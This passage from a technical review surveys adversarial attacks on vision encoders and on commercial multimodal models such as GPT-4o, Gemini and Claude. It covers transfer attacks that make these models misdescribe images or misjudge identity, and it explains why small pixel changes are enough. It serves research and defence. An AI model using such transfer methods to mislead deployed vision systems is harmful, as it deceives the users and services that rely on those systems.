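Show-and-Tell's network descended from the attacked classifier. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, attacked object detectors and segmentation models that had no such link. Their method lowers the "contrast" of a feature map in the way that a photo editor lowers the contrast of a picture:

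minimise over δ: standard deviation of φ_k(x + δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

To see why this might work, suppose a later unit computes y = w · a from the activations a. Reducing the standard deviation of the activations moves each one towards their average, which changes y in proportion to −Cov(w, a), the negative of the covariance between weights and activations. A unit that responds strongly to an image usually has its large weights where the activations are large, so the covariance is positive and the response falls, whatever the unit's task.

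The argument explains why responses weaken but not why a label would change. If every activation shrinks towards the average by the same proportion, and each class's weights have the same sum, the gaps between class scores also shrink by that proportion, so the highest-scoring class stays the same. Errors must therefore come from uneven shrinking, nonlinear layers, or detectors that discard weak responses.

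On VGG-16, attacks on middle layers did the most damage and reduced the standard deviation most. Lu and colleagues suggest that the limit on pixel changes restricts how much early layers can change, while late layers have little spread to remove.

Lu and colleagues tested dispersion reduction with a budget of 16/255 and three ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. Averaged over 30 combinations of surrogate, detector and dataset, detection precision on a scale of 0 to 100 was 12.8 under dispersion reduction and 16.7 under the best output attack. For segmentation, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 20.0 under dispersion reduction and 25.9 under the best output attack. However, the averages for the output attacks mix runs of 20 and 100 steps, while dispersion reduction always ran for 100. Counting only the 100-step runs lowers the output attacks' figures to 14.7 and 23.3,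 which removes about half of dispersion reduction's advantage. Attacks on a classifier's scores evidently also harm detectors a great deal.

Lu and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's commercial vision service, with 100 images per task. Perturbations made on VGG-16 left 23 percent of the service's image labels unchanged, compared with 39 percent for the best output attack. The service read 4.1 percent of words correctly, compared with about 16 percent. The text result is more striking because VGG-16 had not been trained to recognize text. The output attacks again had only 20 steps.

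### Attacking an encoder without a label

Many developers now start from one pretrained encoder and add a small "head" for each task. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked such encoders without using any head. One was DINOv2, which learns from images alone. If φ(x) is the encoder's output and μ is the average output over a set of ordinary images, the attacker solves:

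minimise over δ: cos( φ(x + δ) − μ, φ(x) − μ )

Subtracting μ matters because the features of some encoders share a large common component. Suppose the average μ is (10, 0), the clean features are (10, 1) and the attacked features are (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features is 0.98, which makes the change look small. Subtracting μ leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

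The attack took 50 gradient steps and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Pulfer and colleagues also matched the attacks' overall strength, at a typical change of about 1 percent of the brightness range, to compare them fairly. The table gives the results for a small DINOv2 model with one head for classification and another for segmentation. The class token is an extra token that summarises the image, and the patch tokens describe its parts.

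| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Label-free, on the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Label-free, on the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| On the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| On the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The label-free attack on the patch tokens damaged each task nearly as much as the attack designed for that task. But the attack on the classification head also ruined segmentation, about as thoroughly as the label-free attack on the class token did. With a simple head on a frozen encoder, an attack on the output has to work mainly by changing the encoder's features, so the spread of damage is less surprising here than in a complete classifier.

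The same approach worked on other tasks. On the easiest set of an image-retrieval test, DINOv2's precision fell from 82.1 to 0.6. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet-style photographs, a task it was not specifically trained for, fell from 56 percent to 0.03 percent. An attack on the encoder of SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to, spoiled its outlines in the examples shown.

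Pulfer and colleagues attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a vision-language model, without running its language model. The CIDEr score of its captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4. In one example, the caption changed from three dogs sniffing near a fire hydrant to a cat eating a dead mouse on a table. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell less, from 95.9 to 76.0 percent, but a model can answer many of those correctly by guessing.

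These perturbations rarely worked on a different encoder, even one of another size from the same family. However, in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) used CLIP to attack DINOv2, making a detector of unfamiliar images misjudge which images were unfamiliar. Transfer between encoders seems to depend on the surrogate models and the attack's objective.

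### One pattern for many encoders

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, sought transfer by using more surrogates. They looked for a universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, that makes any image's CLIP features as dissimilar as possible from the clean ones. Their largest collection held 64 CLIP encoders. Each step used only some of them, favouring those that the current perturbation fooled least and those that earlier steps had seldom used.

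They measured success as the relative drop in a task's score, so a fall in accuracy from 80 to 20 percent counts as a 75 percent drop. In a test with few classes, a model reduced to random guessing still gets some answers right, which keeps its drop below 100 percent. On CIFAR-10, random guessing scores 10 percent, which would be an 89 percent drop for a model that began at 90 percent.

The average drop across eight datasets and nine encoders outside the collection was 48.4 percent with one surrogate, 69.2 percent with 16 and 75.6 percent with 64. The best universal pattern from the earlier data-free method of Mopuri and colleagues caused a 40.7 percent drop. The number of surrogates mattered much more than the rule for choosing them, since choosing at random from the 16 still caused a 66.9 percent drop.

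The same pattern harmed vision-language models, though unevenly. With 64 surrogates, caption scores on one standard dataset fell by 64.1 percent for BLIP-2 but only 29.6 percent for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4's accuracy on one set of questions fell by 4.0 percent. A weakness shared by CLIP-style encoders therefore does not determine how badly the systems that use them will fail.

The perturbations unexpectedly resembled buildings with scraps of text-like shapes, whereas untargeted perturbations usually look like meaningless texture. These patterns grew clearer as the number of surrogates rose. The encoders linked them to other things, such as cheese. The attack may work partly by adding strong features of its own rather than erasing those of the photograph.

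### Damaged features or a fragile downstream model

When an attack causes a wrong caption or label, it may have removed the relevant information from the features. Or the information may still be there, but the downstream model relies on other directions in the features that are easy to change. Failure on many tasks at once doesn't show which of these happened, because the heads all learned from clean features and may all rely on the same easily changed directions.

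An attack can score perfectly on the label-free objective without destroying any information. In the example above, the attack turned the centred features (0, 1) into (0, −1). These vectors have the lowest possible cosine similarity, yet a head that reversed the sign would recover the original exactly.

Pulfer and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment comes closest to addressing the question. They computed label-free perturbations on the public encoders and tested them on copies they had fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

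| Encoder | Accuracy under attack, no fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the effect. However, it changed the encoder as well as the head, so the attacked photograph no longer produced the features that the attacker had computed. The result shows that the perturbation was specific to the old weights. It is no evidence that the old attacked features were still usable, and an attacker who obtained the new weights could start again. (Fine-tuning on attacked images, which aims to make the encoder itself robust, is a different procedure.)

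It also fits poorly with the captioning result, where the Feature Disruptive Attack still worked after two million steps of fine-tuning. The low learning rate may have kept the captioner's early layers close to the original, or an attack on every layer may depend less on the details of the last one. None of these studies ran both attacks on the same fine-tuned model, so either explanation could be right.

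A cleaner test would freeze the encoder, train a new head on attacked features and try it on attacked images it had not seen. Success would suggest that the information had survived, but the head might instead have learned to recognise traces of the attack that differ by class. The test would therefore need several kinds of attack.

### Misleading commercial multimodal models

The weights of commercial models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not public, but public encoders can serve as surrogates. The usual attack follows Sabour and colleagues in altering a photograph so that its features match those of a target picture. The attacker hopes that the commercial model will then describe the target.

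In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduce M-Attack. At each step, it crops a random region covering at least half of the altered photograph, enlarges it to full size, and moves its features towards those of the target in three CLIP encoders. After 300 steps, many overlapping regions have some of the target's features. Matching the whole image instead brought the features closer to the target's in these surrogate encoders but transferred worst to other models, which again suggests overfitting.

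M-Attack uses one summary vector for each crop. FOA-Attack, which Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, adds the patch tokens. It groups each image's patch features into three or five clusters and pairs the clusters of the two images at the lowest total cost:

loss = 1 − cos(X, Y) + η · Σ C_ab π_ab

X and Y are the summary vectors of the altered and target images. C_ab is the dissimilarity between cluster a of the altered image and cluster b of the target, π_ab is the share of a that goes to b, and η sets the weight of this part.

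Suppose cluster A₁ is 0.1 from T₁ and 0.3 from T₂, while A₂ is 0.2 from T₁ and 0.8 from T₂. If each cluster were matched to its nearest counterpart, both would be matched to T₁, and nothing in the altered image would come to resemble T₂. The complete pairing with the smallest total distance is A₁ with T₂ and A₂ with T₁, which totals 0.5 instead of 0.9. The method uses a slightly softened version that allows fractional pairings.

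A forced pairing can be misleading when a cluster has no good counterpart. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore relaxes the pairing requirement for weakly matched clusters. It also varies the altered image's brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on the peculiarities of one encoder.

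Success rates for these attacks depend heavily on how success is defined. Li and colleagues used two tests. In the first, the commercial model captioned the images, and a language model rated the similarity between the altered image's caption and the target's from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. In the second, people listed keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many appeared in the description. The results below are for 100 images at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

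| Model | Caption similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 3% |

The figure of over 90 percent therefore means that the description had something in common with the target, though it seldom matched in full. Reasoning before answering did not protect o1, perhaps because it reasons in text about an image it has already misperceived. A smaller perturbation budget lowered the success rate considerably. Measured by caption similarity, the rate at 8/255 was 82 percent on GPT-4o, 46 percent on Gemini and 5 percent on Claude 3.5, and at 4/255 it was 26, 11 and 1 percent.

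*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reported far lower success rates on images from Flickr30K, a collection of everyday scenes. M-Attack succeeded on 9.7 percent of targeted attempts against GPT-4o and 9.8 percent against GPT-5, while FOA-Attack reached 10.2 and 11.7 percent. This test also compared a similarity score with a fixed threshold. These rates are so far below 95 percent that a single success rate would misrepresent either method. When any sufficiently wrong description counted as a success, M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o rose to 36.6 percent.

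Attacks of this kind still worked on models from 2026. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessed through their ordinary web pages, describing an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings and identifying an altered image of a panda as a dog. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

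*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested whether models could recognise that an altered portrait and its original showed the same person. The attackers altered an AI-generated portrait of a woman to match the CLIP features of an AI-generated portrait of a man. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 all answered that the two pictures showed different people, and Claude cited their apparent genders.

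In one of the same work's altered images, people can make out a figure of the target holding a cigarette, along with legible pieces of words. A model that mentions the figure is partly describing what is faintly visible, so its features may be accurate rather than damaged. Perturbations that transfer well seem especially likely to contain recognizable shapes, as the building-like patterns from the CLIP collections suggest. Asking people to describe the altered images would show how much of the success comes from visible content.

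Outsiders can't inspect the features of a closed model, so its answers are the only direct evidence of how an attack affects it. The nearest substitute is to examine encoders other than the surrogate, which is the encoder used to create the attack. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which includes GPT-5.4 among its targets, maps how far each patch's features moved in its surrogate, a CLIP encoder. It also maps which regions matter to a second CLIP encoder. The attack concentrates its changes on the regions that correspond to the words of a description. Features moved substantially in those regions and less in the background.

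### Layers made of named concepts

In most networks, a given direction in the features has no known meaning. A concept-bottleneck model avoids this by making one layer a list of named attributes, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing". The first part of the model estimates each attribute from the image as a number between 0 and 1. The second part, usually a single linear layer, computes the class from those numbers alone.

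Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculated the smallest change in the concepts that would alter the class. If the true class y leads the target class t by a margin m, and w_y and w_t are their weights, the two scores become equal after the change:

δ_c = m · (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²

Suppose "hawk" has weight 2 on "curved beak" and "crane" has weight 2 on "long legs", with all other weights zero. An image with activations of 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.6 for "long legs" scores 1.8 for hawk and 1.2 for crane. The margin is 0.6, and the formula lowers "curved beak" by 0.15 and raises "long legs" by the same amount. Both activations end at 0.75, so the classes tie, and any further push in that direction changes the prediction to crane. With more than two classes, the attacker also has to keep the target's score above all the others.

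This calculation edits the concepts directly, whereas a real attacker has to change pixels. Sridhar proves that a larger concept change requires a larger pixel change if the first part of the model has limited sensitivity, but not that a small pixel change can produce the desired concepts. In one illustrated case, PGD with a limit of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, did change the model's prediction from black-footed albatross to least auklet.

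On 15 bird species with 312 attributes, the undefended model was 72.2 percent accurate, and the average change needed, measured as a distance, was 0.46. Sridhar then added a training penalty on small distances. The summary reports a rise in distance to over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 percent, but those figures come from different settings. Accuracy was 70.2 percent at the setting with the small loss, where the distance was 14.3, and 61.6 percent at the setting where the distance reached about 4,250.

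The larger distance is also hard to interpret. Two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 can't be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest class boundary were 4,250 away, no concept list could lie beyond it, and a linear classifier would give every bird the same label. A model that is right 61.6 percent of the time on 15 species must give different labels to different birds, so the figure can't be a plain distance between concept lists. Robust accuracy under a pixel attack fitted to the defence would be a more useful measure.

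## Theory and small models: why small changes reach the features

The experiments so far show that an attacker can alter a network's features by changing each pixel value by a few percent. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why such small changes are enough, and each implies something different about the middle layers.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | What should happen in the middle layers |
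|---|---|---|
| Growth through layers | Each layer can stretch the change it receives | The change can grow with depth, in any features |
| Linearity | Many tiny changes add up in the same direction | Features move in proportion to the perturbation, and one gradient step does most of the damage |
| Fragile patterns | Networks use real patterns that people don't notice | Attacked features look like those of the attacker's class |
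| Superposition | Features share directions, so changing one affects others | Many unrelated features become active together |

These explanations don't exclude one another. A network could be nearly linear, rely on fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions.

### How far the features can move

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For layer k of a network, it is the smallest number L_k that satisfies

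‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖ ≤ L_k ‖δ‖

for every image x and every perturbation δ. The double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length. If L_k is 5, a perturbation of length 1 can't move the features by more than 5.

The exact constant is hard to compute for a large network, but an upper bound follows from taking the layers one at a time. If the first layer stretches distances by at most c₁, its output moves by at most c₁‖δ‖. The second layer receives that movement and stretches it by at most c₂, so its output moves by at most c₂c₁‖δ‖. Continuing to layer k gives the product bound:

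L_k ≤ c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The matrix stretches distances by at most a factor of its largest singular value, and adding the constant doesn't change them. ReLU never increases distances. For example, 3 and −2 are 5 apart before ReLU and 3 apart after it. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, can't increase distances either if the windows don't overlap. The largest singular value of the weights can therefore serve as c for the whole layer.

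*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) calculated these factors for AlexNet. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) did the same for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet.

| Layer of AlexNet | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 2.75 | 0.26 |
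| Second convolution | 10 | 6.8 |
| Third convolution | 7 | 6.5 |
| Fourth convolution | 7.5 | 13.4 |
| Fifth convolution | 11 | 16.1 |
| Product of the five | about 15,900 | about 2,510 |

The three fully connected layers contribute factors of 3.12, 4 and 4 in the first copy, which brings the product for the whole network to about 793,000. The product is this large even though no single layer has an extreme factor. For GoogLeNet, which has many more layers, Zou and colleagues got a product of nearly ten trillion.

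Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large bound fails to rule out adversarial examples but does not show that they exist. A small bound does guarantee that small perturbations have small effects.

### Why the bound is far above what happens

Zou and colleagues compared the AlexNet bound of 2,510 with two measurements. First they took a million pairs of ImageNet photographs and divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between its pixels. The largest ratio was 0.0073. Then they calculated the greatest stretch that a very small change to each of 500 photographs could produce. The largest value was 1.44, less than a thousandth of the bound.

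The product bound is too high partly because the directions that each layer stretches most rarely line up. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal changes by 10 and leaves vertical ones alone, while the next stretches vertical changes by 10 and leaves horizontal ones alone. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 100, but no change grows by more than 10. ReLU and pooling also shrink many distances. When Zou and colleagues removed ReLU, the largest ratio between photographs rose from 0.0073 to 0.091 in AlexNet, and from 0.048 to 1,100 in GoogLeNet.

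Per unit of pixel change, a tiny step in the worst direction moved AlexNet's features up to about 200 times as far as swapping one photograph for another did (1.44 versus 0.0073). If that rate held for larger steps, a perturbation 200 times smaller than the difference between two photographs could move the features as far as replacing the photograph. But the rate falls as the step grows, and the worst direction differs between photographs.

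Zou and colleagues also moved 50 photographs along their worst directions until AlexNet's label changed. This took a perturbation of length roughly 1,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.5. Most random directions were less effective. Zou and colleagues calculated the worst directions from the features alone, without labels, so high sensitivity in the features was enough to find directions that also damaged the classification.

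A value measured on one photograph may not hold for the images around it. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) derived bounds that hold throughout a neighborhood of a given image, partly by tracking which activations are zero there. These bounds were tighter than global ones and, for AlexNet and VGG-16, gave the largest perturbation sizes proven harmless at the time.

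Lipschitz constants limit how far features can move but do not predict which features will change or whether a later layer will use the change. They are consistent with both the growth that Liao and colleagues measured and the early-layer attacks that faded in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's network.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like a single linear unit, in which many small input changes matched to the weights add up. Designers prefer nearly linear components because these are easier to train.

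Their main evidence was that one gradient step is often enough to cause a misclassification. They first attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the single step is the best possible attack. With a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the attacked images at the same budget. This budget is about eight times the usual 8/255, but people could still read the digits because they are nearly black and white.

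Training the deeper network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack left its error rate under attack at 86 to 90 percent, whereas training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9 percent. Noise mostly cancels out in a sum, so it seldom shifts the digits in the directions that an attacker would use.

If a network were linear up to a middle layer, doubling a perturbation would double the change in the features, and repeated steps would add little over a single step. Large image classifiers are only roughly linear in this sense, as the failure of Sabour and colleagues' linearised attack showed. PGD relies on linearity only over the short distance of each step.

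Linearity also doesn't explain which directions are dangerous. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible but argue that the arrangement of the features determines where the network is sensitive. A network made of simple parts isn't necessarily vulnerable, either. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, with enough hidden units, it can keep its output constant around each training image, which a linear classifier can't do while still telling the images apart.

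They also tried adding perturbations to hidden layers during training. Networks whose activations had no upper limit learned to make those activations very large, which made the perturbation relatively small. A developer who limits feature changes by their absolute size could run into the same problem, because rescaling the features changes the measurement without changing what the network computes.

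### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. They say photographs contain patterns that help predict the label but that a very small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't discourage it from using them.

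In their best-known experiment, which Gorton and Lewis summarise, they trained new networks on images that all looked mislabelled to a person. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The new networks still learned to classify ordinary photographs correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain something that also helps to recognise real cats.

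If this is the whole explanation, the middle layers are working properly when an attack succeeds. They detect a real pattern that the attacker has added, so the attacked features should resemble those of the target class. The late units that Dong and colleagues studied behaved this way, with bird detectors firing for images that contained no birds. The explanation would also account for attacks that transfer between models, since networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same patterns.

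Two results fit this explanation less well. PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in ResNet18's last group of blocks, although a pattern typical of the target class should activate about as many features as an ordinary photograph does. Feature matching also worked in networks with random weights, which had not learned any patterns. But feature matching copies activations rather than changing a label, so this result narrows what the explanation covers without contradicting the experiment with wrong labels.

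Gorton and Lewis interpret that experiment differently. They suggest that a perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of useful features that overlap with the cat feature, and that training on these mixtures teaches the network something about real cats. Stevinson and colleagues add that a pattern's fragility depends on the network as well as the data, because the same pattern can be robust if a network represents it in a direction unrelated to the decision.

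### Superposition

Many researchers think of a concept such as "fur" as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than m concepts, so some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose concept i has direction v_i, of length 1, and is active with strength a_i. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the a_i v_i. Reading concept j from them gives:

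v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over every i other than j

The first term is the concept's real strength, and the rest is interference from other concepts. On ordinary images, few concepts are active at once, so the interference is usually small and the network can learn a threshold that removes it. An attacker can activate many concepts slightly so that their interference adds up. If 40 other concepts each overlap with "fur" by 0.2, activating each at 0.05 adds 0.01 per concept but 0.4 in total, enough to pass a threshold of 0.3. Gorton and Lewis argue that the effect compounds, because the false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

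In many classifiers, some of the class weight vectors must overlap. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, so its weight vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. ResNet-50 uses 2,048 numbers, so its vectors could in principle all be at right angles.

### The best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to analyse exactly. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input x into a few numbers, h = W_e x, and computes class scores from them, z = W_d h. Because the true class follows from a fixed rule, they could check whether a perturbation had made the network misclassify the input or had changed the true class.

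Let j be the class the network currently outputs and k the class the attacker wants (here k labels a class, not a layer). If w_j and w_k are the rows of W_d that produce their scores, the gap between the scores is:

z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · W_e x

Adding δ to the input raises this gap by (w_k − w_j) · W_e δ. The same quantity can be written as g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). The transposed matrix W_eᵀ carries a direction in the compressed layer back to the inputs. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points along g has the largest dot product with it, so the best perturbation is:

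δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each input should therefore change in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j. An input that is evidence for a third class helps the attacker if its direction overlaps with that difference.

A network with four classes and one input per class can compress the inputs into two dimensions along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and use the same directions to compute the scores. The compressed layer then contains only two values, input 1 minus input 3 and input 2 minus input 4. This works well if only one or two inputs are active at a time. It can fail without any attacker if inputs with opposite directions are active together. With inputs of 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0, the two values are 0.2 and 0.3, so the network outputs class 2 although class 1 has the largest input.

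Inputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0 are a clear case of class 1. To move this case towards class 2, we use the difference w₂ − w₁, which is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the best perturbation changes all four inputs by the same amount, lowering the first and fourth and raising the second and third. The table shows where the two scores tie, ignoring limits on the input range. The last row is for the same network with enough dimensions to keep all four directions at right angles.

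| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Length of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked, two dimensions | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Attacked, four dimensions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

In two dimensions, a budget just above 0.5 makes the network output class 2, although input 1 is still by far the largest and the true class is still 1. In four dimensions, the attacker needs 0.71, at which point the evidence for the two classes is equal. Any larger perturbation also changes the true class, so class 2 is then the correct output. Superposition therefore allows a smaller perturbation to change the output and makes the new output wrong.

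The example works without the negative value in the second row. If inputs can't go below zero, the attacker can leave input 4 alone and change each of the others by a third. This change has length 0.58, still less than 0.71, and the true class is still 1.

### Attacks on the small network

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on networks of this kind and compared its perturbations with the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of 0. Adding ReLU to the output hardly changed the results for the two larger sizes.

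This agreement is a weaker test of superposition than it appears, because the formula gives the best attack direction in any linear network, including one with no overlap, and PGD follows gradients that closely reflect that direction. Comparisons between networks with more and less compression are better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each budget tested produced no adversarial examples. When the team forced a single class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not perturb its inputs.

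They also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as compression increased.

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also gives the attacker more wrong classes to target, which could explain part of the decline along each row. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes reduces this problem, and it shows that compression also affects robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 92.0 percent with five classes in five dimensions, but 75.8 percent with four classes in two dimensions and 31.0 percent with six classes in two dimensions.

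The small network may also explain why attacks transfer between models. If one model's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps between directions are the same in both models. The rotation then cancels out of the formula for δ, so both models have the same best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were by changing which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. With independent inputs, separately trained models arranged their classes differently, and 5 percent of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised transfer to 33 percent. When neighbouring classes around a ring tended to be active together, nearly every model learned the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98 percent.

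### From the small network to image classifiers

To test the idea on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer (a bottleneck) just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they calculated how strongly the pixel perturbation pushed towards every class. They checked whether this pattern matched the overlaps between the classes' weight vectors. They left out the original and target classes, which would match automatically. The table gives results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255. "Corrupted images" have ordinary damage such as blur or noise.

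| Bottleneck width | Correlation with overlaps | Average overlap | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted images | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strong in the narrowest layer and mostly disappears when the layer is wide enough for each class to have its own dimension. A ResNet-50's correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 even though its accuracy stayed between 94.5 and 97.2 percent at every width, so poor accuracy in the narrow models doesn't explain the trend. The number of dimensions might explain part of it. In a plane, any movement that raises the target class's score above the original's points within 90 degrees of the predicted direction, and there are far fewer ways to deviate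 from that direction than in ten dimensions. Repeating the calculation with random movements that reach the target class would show how much of the correlation to expect by chance.

The last column is harder to explain if superposition in this layer is the main cause of vulnerability. Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent. As a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, it fell from about 20 to 15 percent. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on corrupted images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not, so low capacity alone can't explain the vulnerability. The wide models must have had some other weakness that attacks could exploit, which might be superposition in earlier layers or something else.

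Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. In vision transformers with no bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions holding 95 percent of the features' variation from 29 to 6. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These main results all concern the classification head, where the weights give each class's direction. In the middle layers, nobody knows the full list of concepts in advance. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary. They expect an attack to use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

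### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested for a causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability by changing one and measuring the other. Their small network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. The network can store more features when each is rarely active, so they controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared in the training data. They then added an adversarial perturbation a tenth as long as the input and measured the damage to the reconstruction.

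Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, as in the four-class example. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect of superposition look smaller than it is, because sparser inputs leave fewer units active for an attack to pass through.

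In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features that the small networks stored per dimension, which is consistent with the earlier result. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often less vulnerable than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount. The formula for δ explains why arrangement would matter, because an overlapping feature helps the attacker only if it lies partly along w_k − w_j.

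For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could only vary robustness and measure superposition, because no method exists for changing superposition in a full-size network. They took ImageNet models adversarially trained at different budgets and fitted sparse autoencoders to their activations. With the same limit on active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another cause. Another possible cause is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would concentrate their activations in fewer directions and make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap less.

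Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They also fitted sparse autoencoders, then calculated each feature's share p_i of the total activation and combined the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Dividing F by the number of neurons, or channels in a convolutional layer, measures superposition. A value above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

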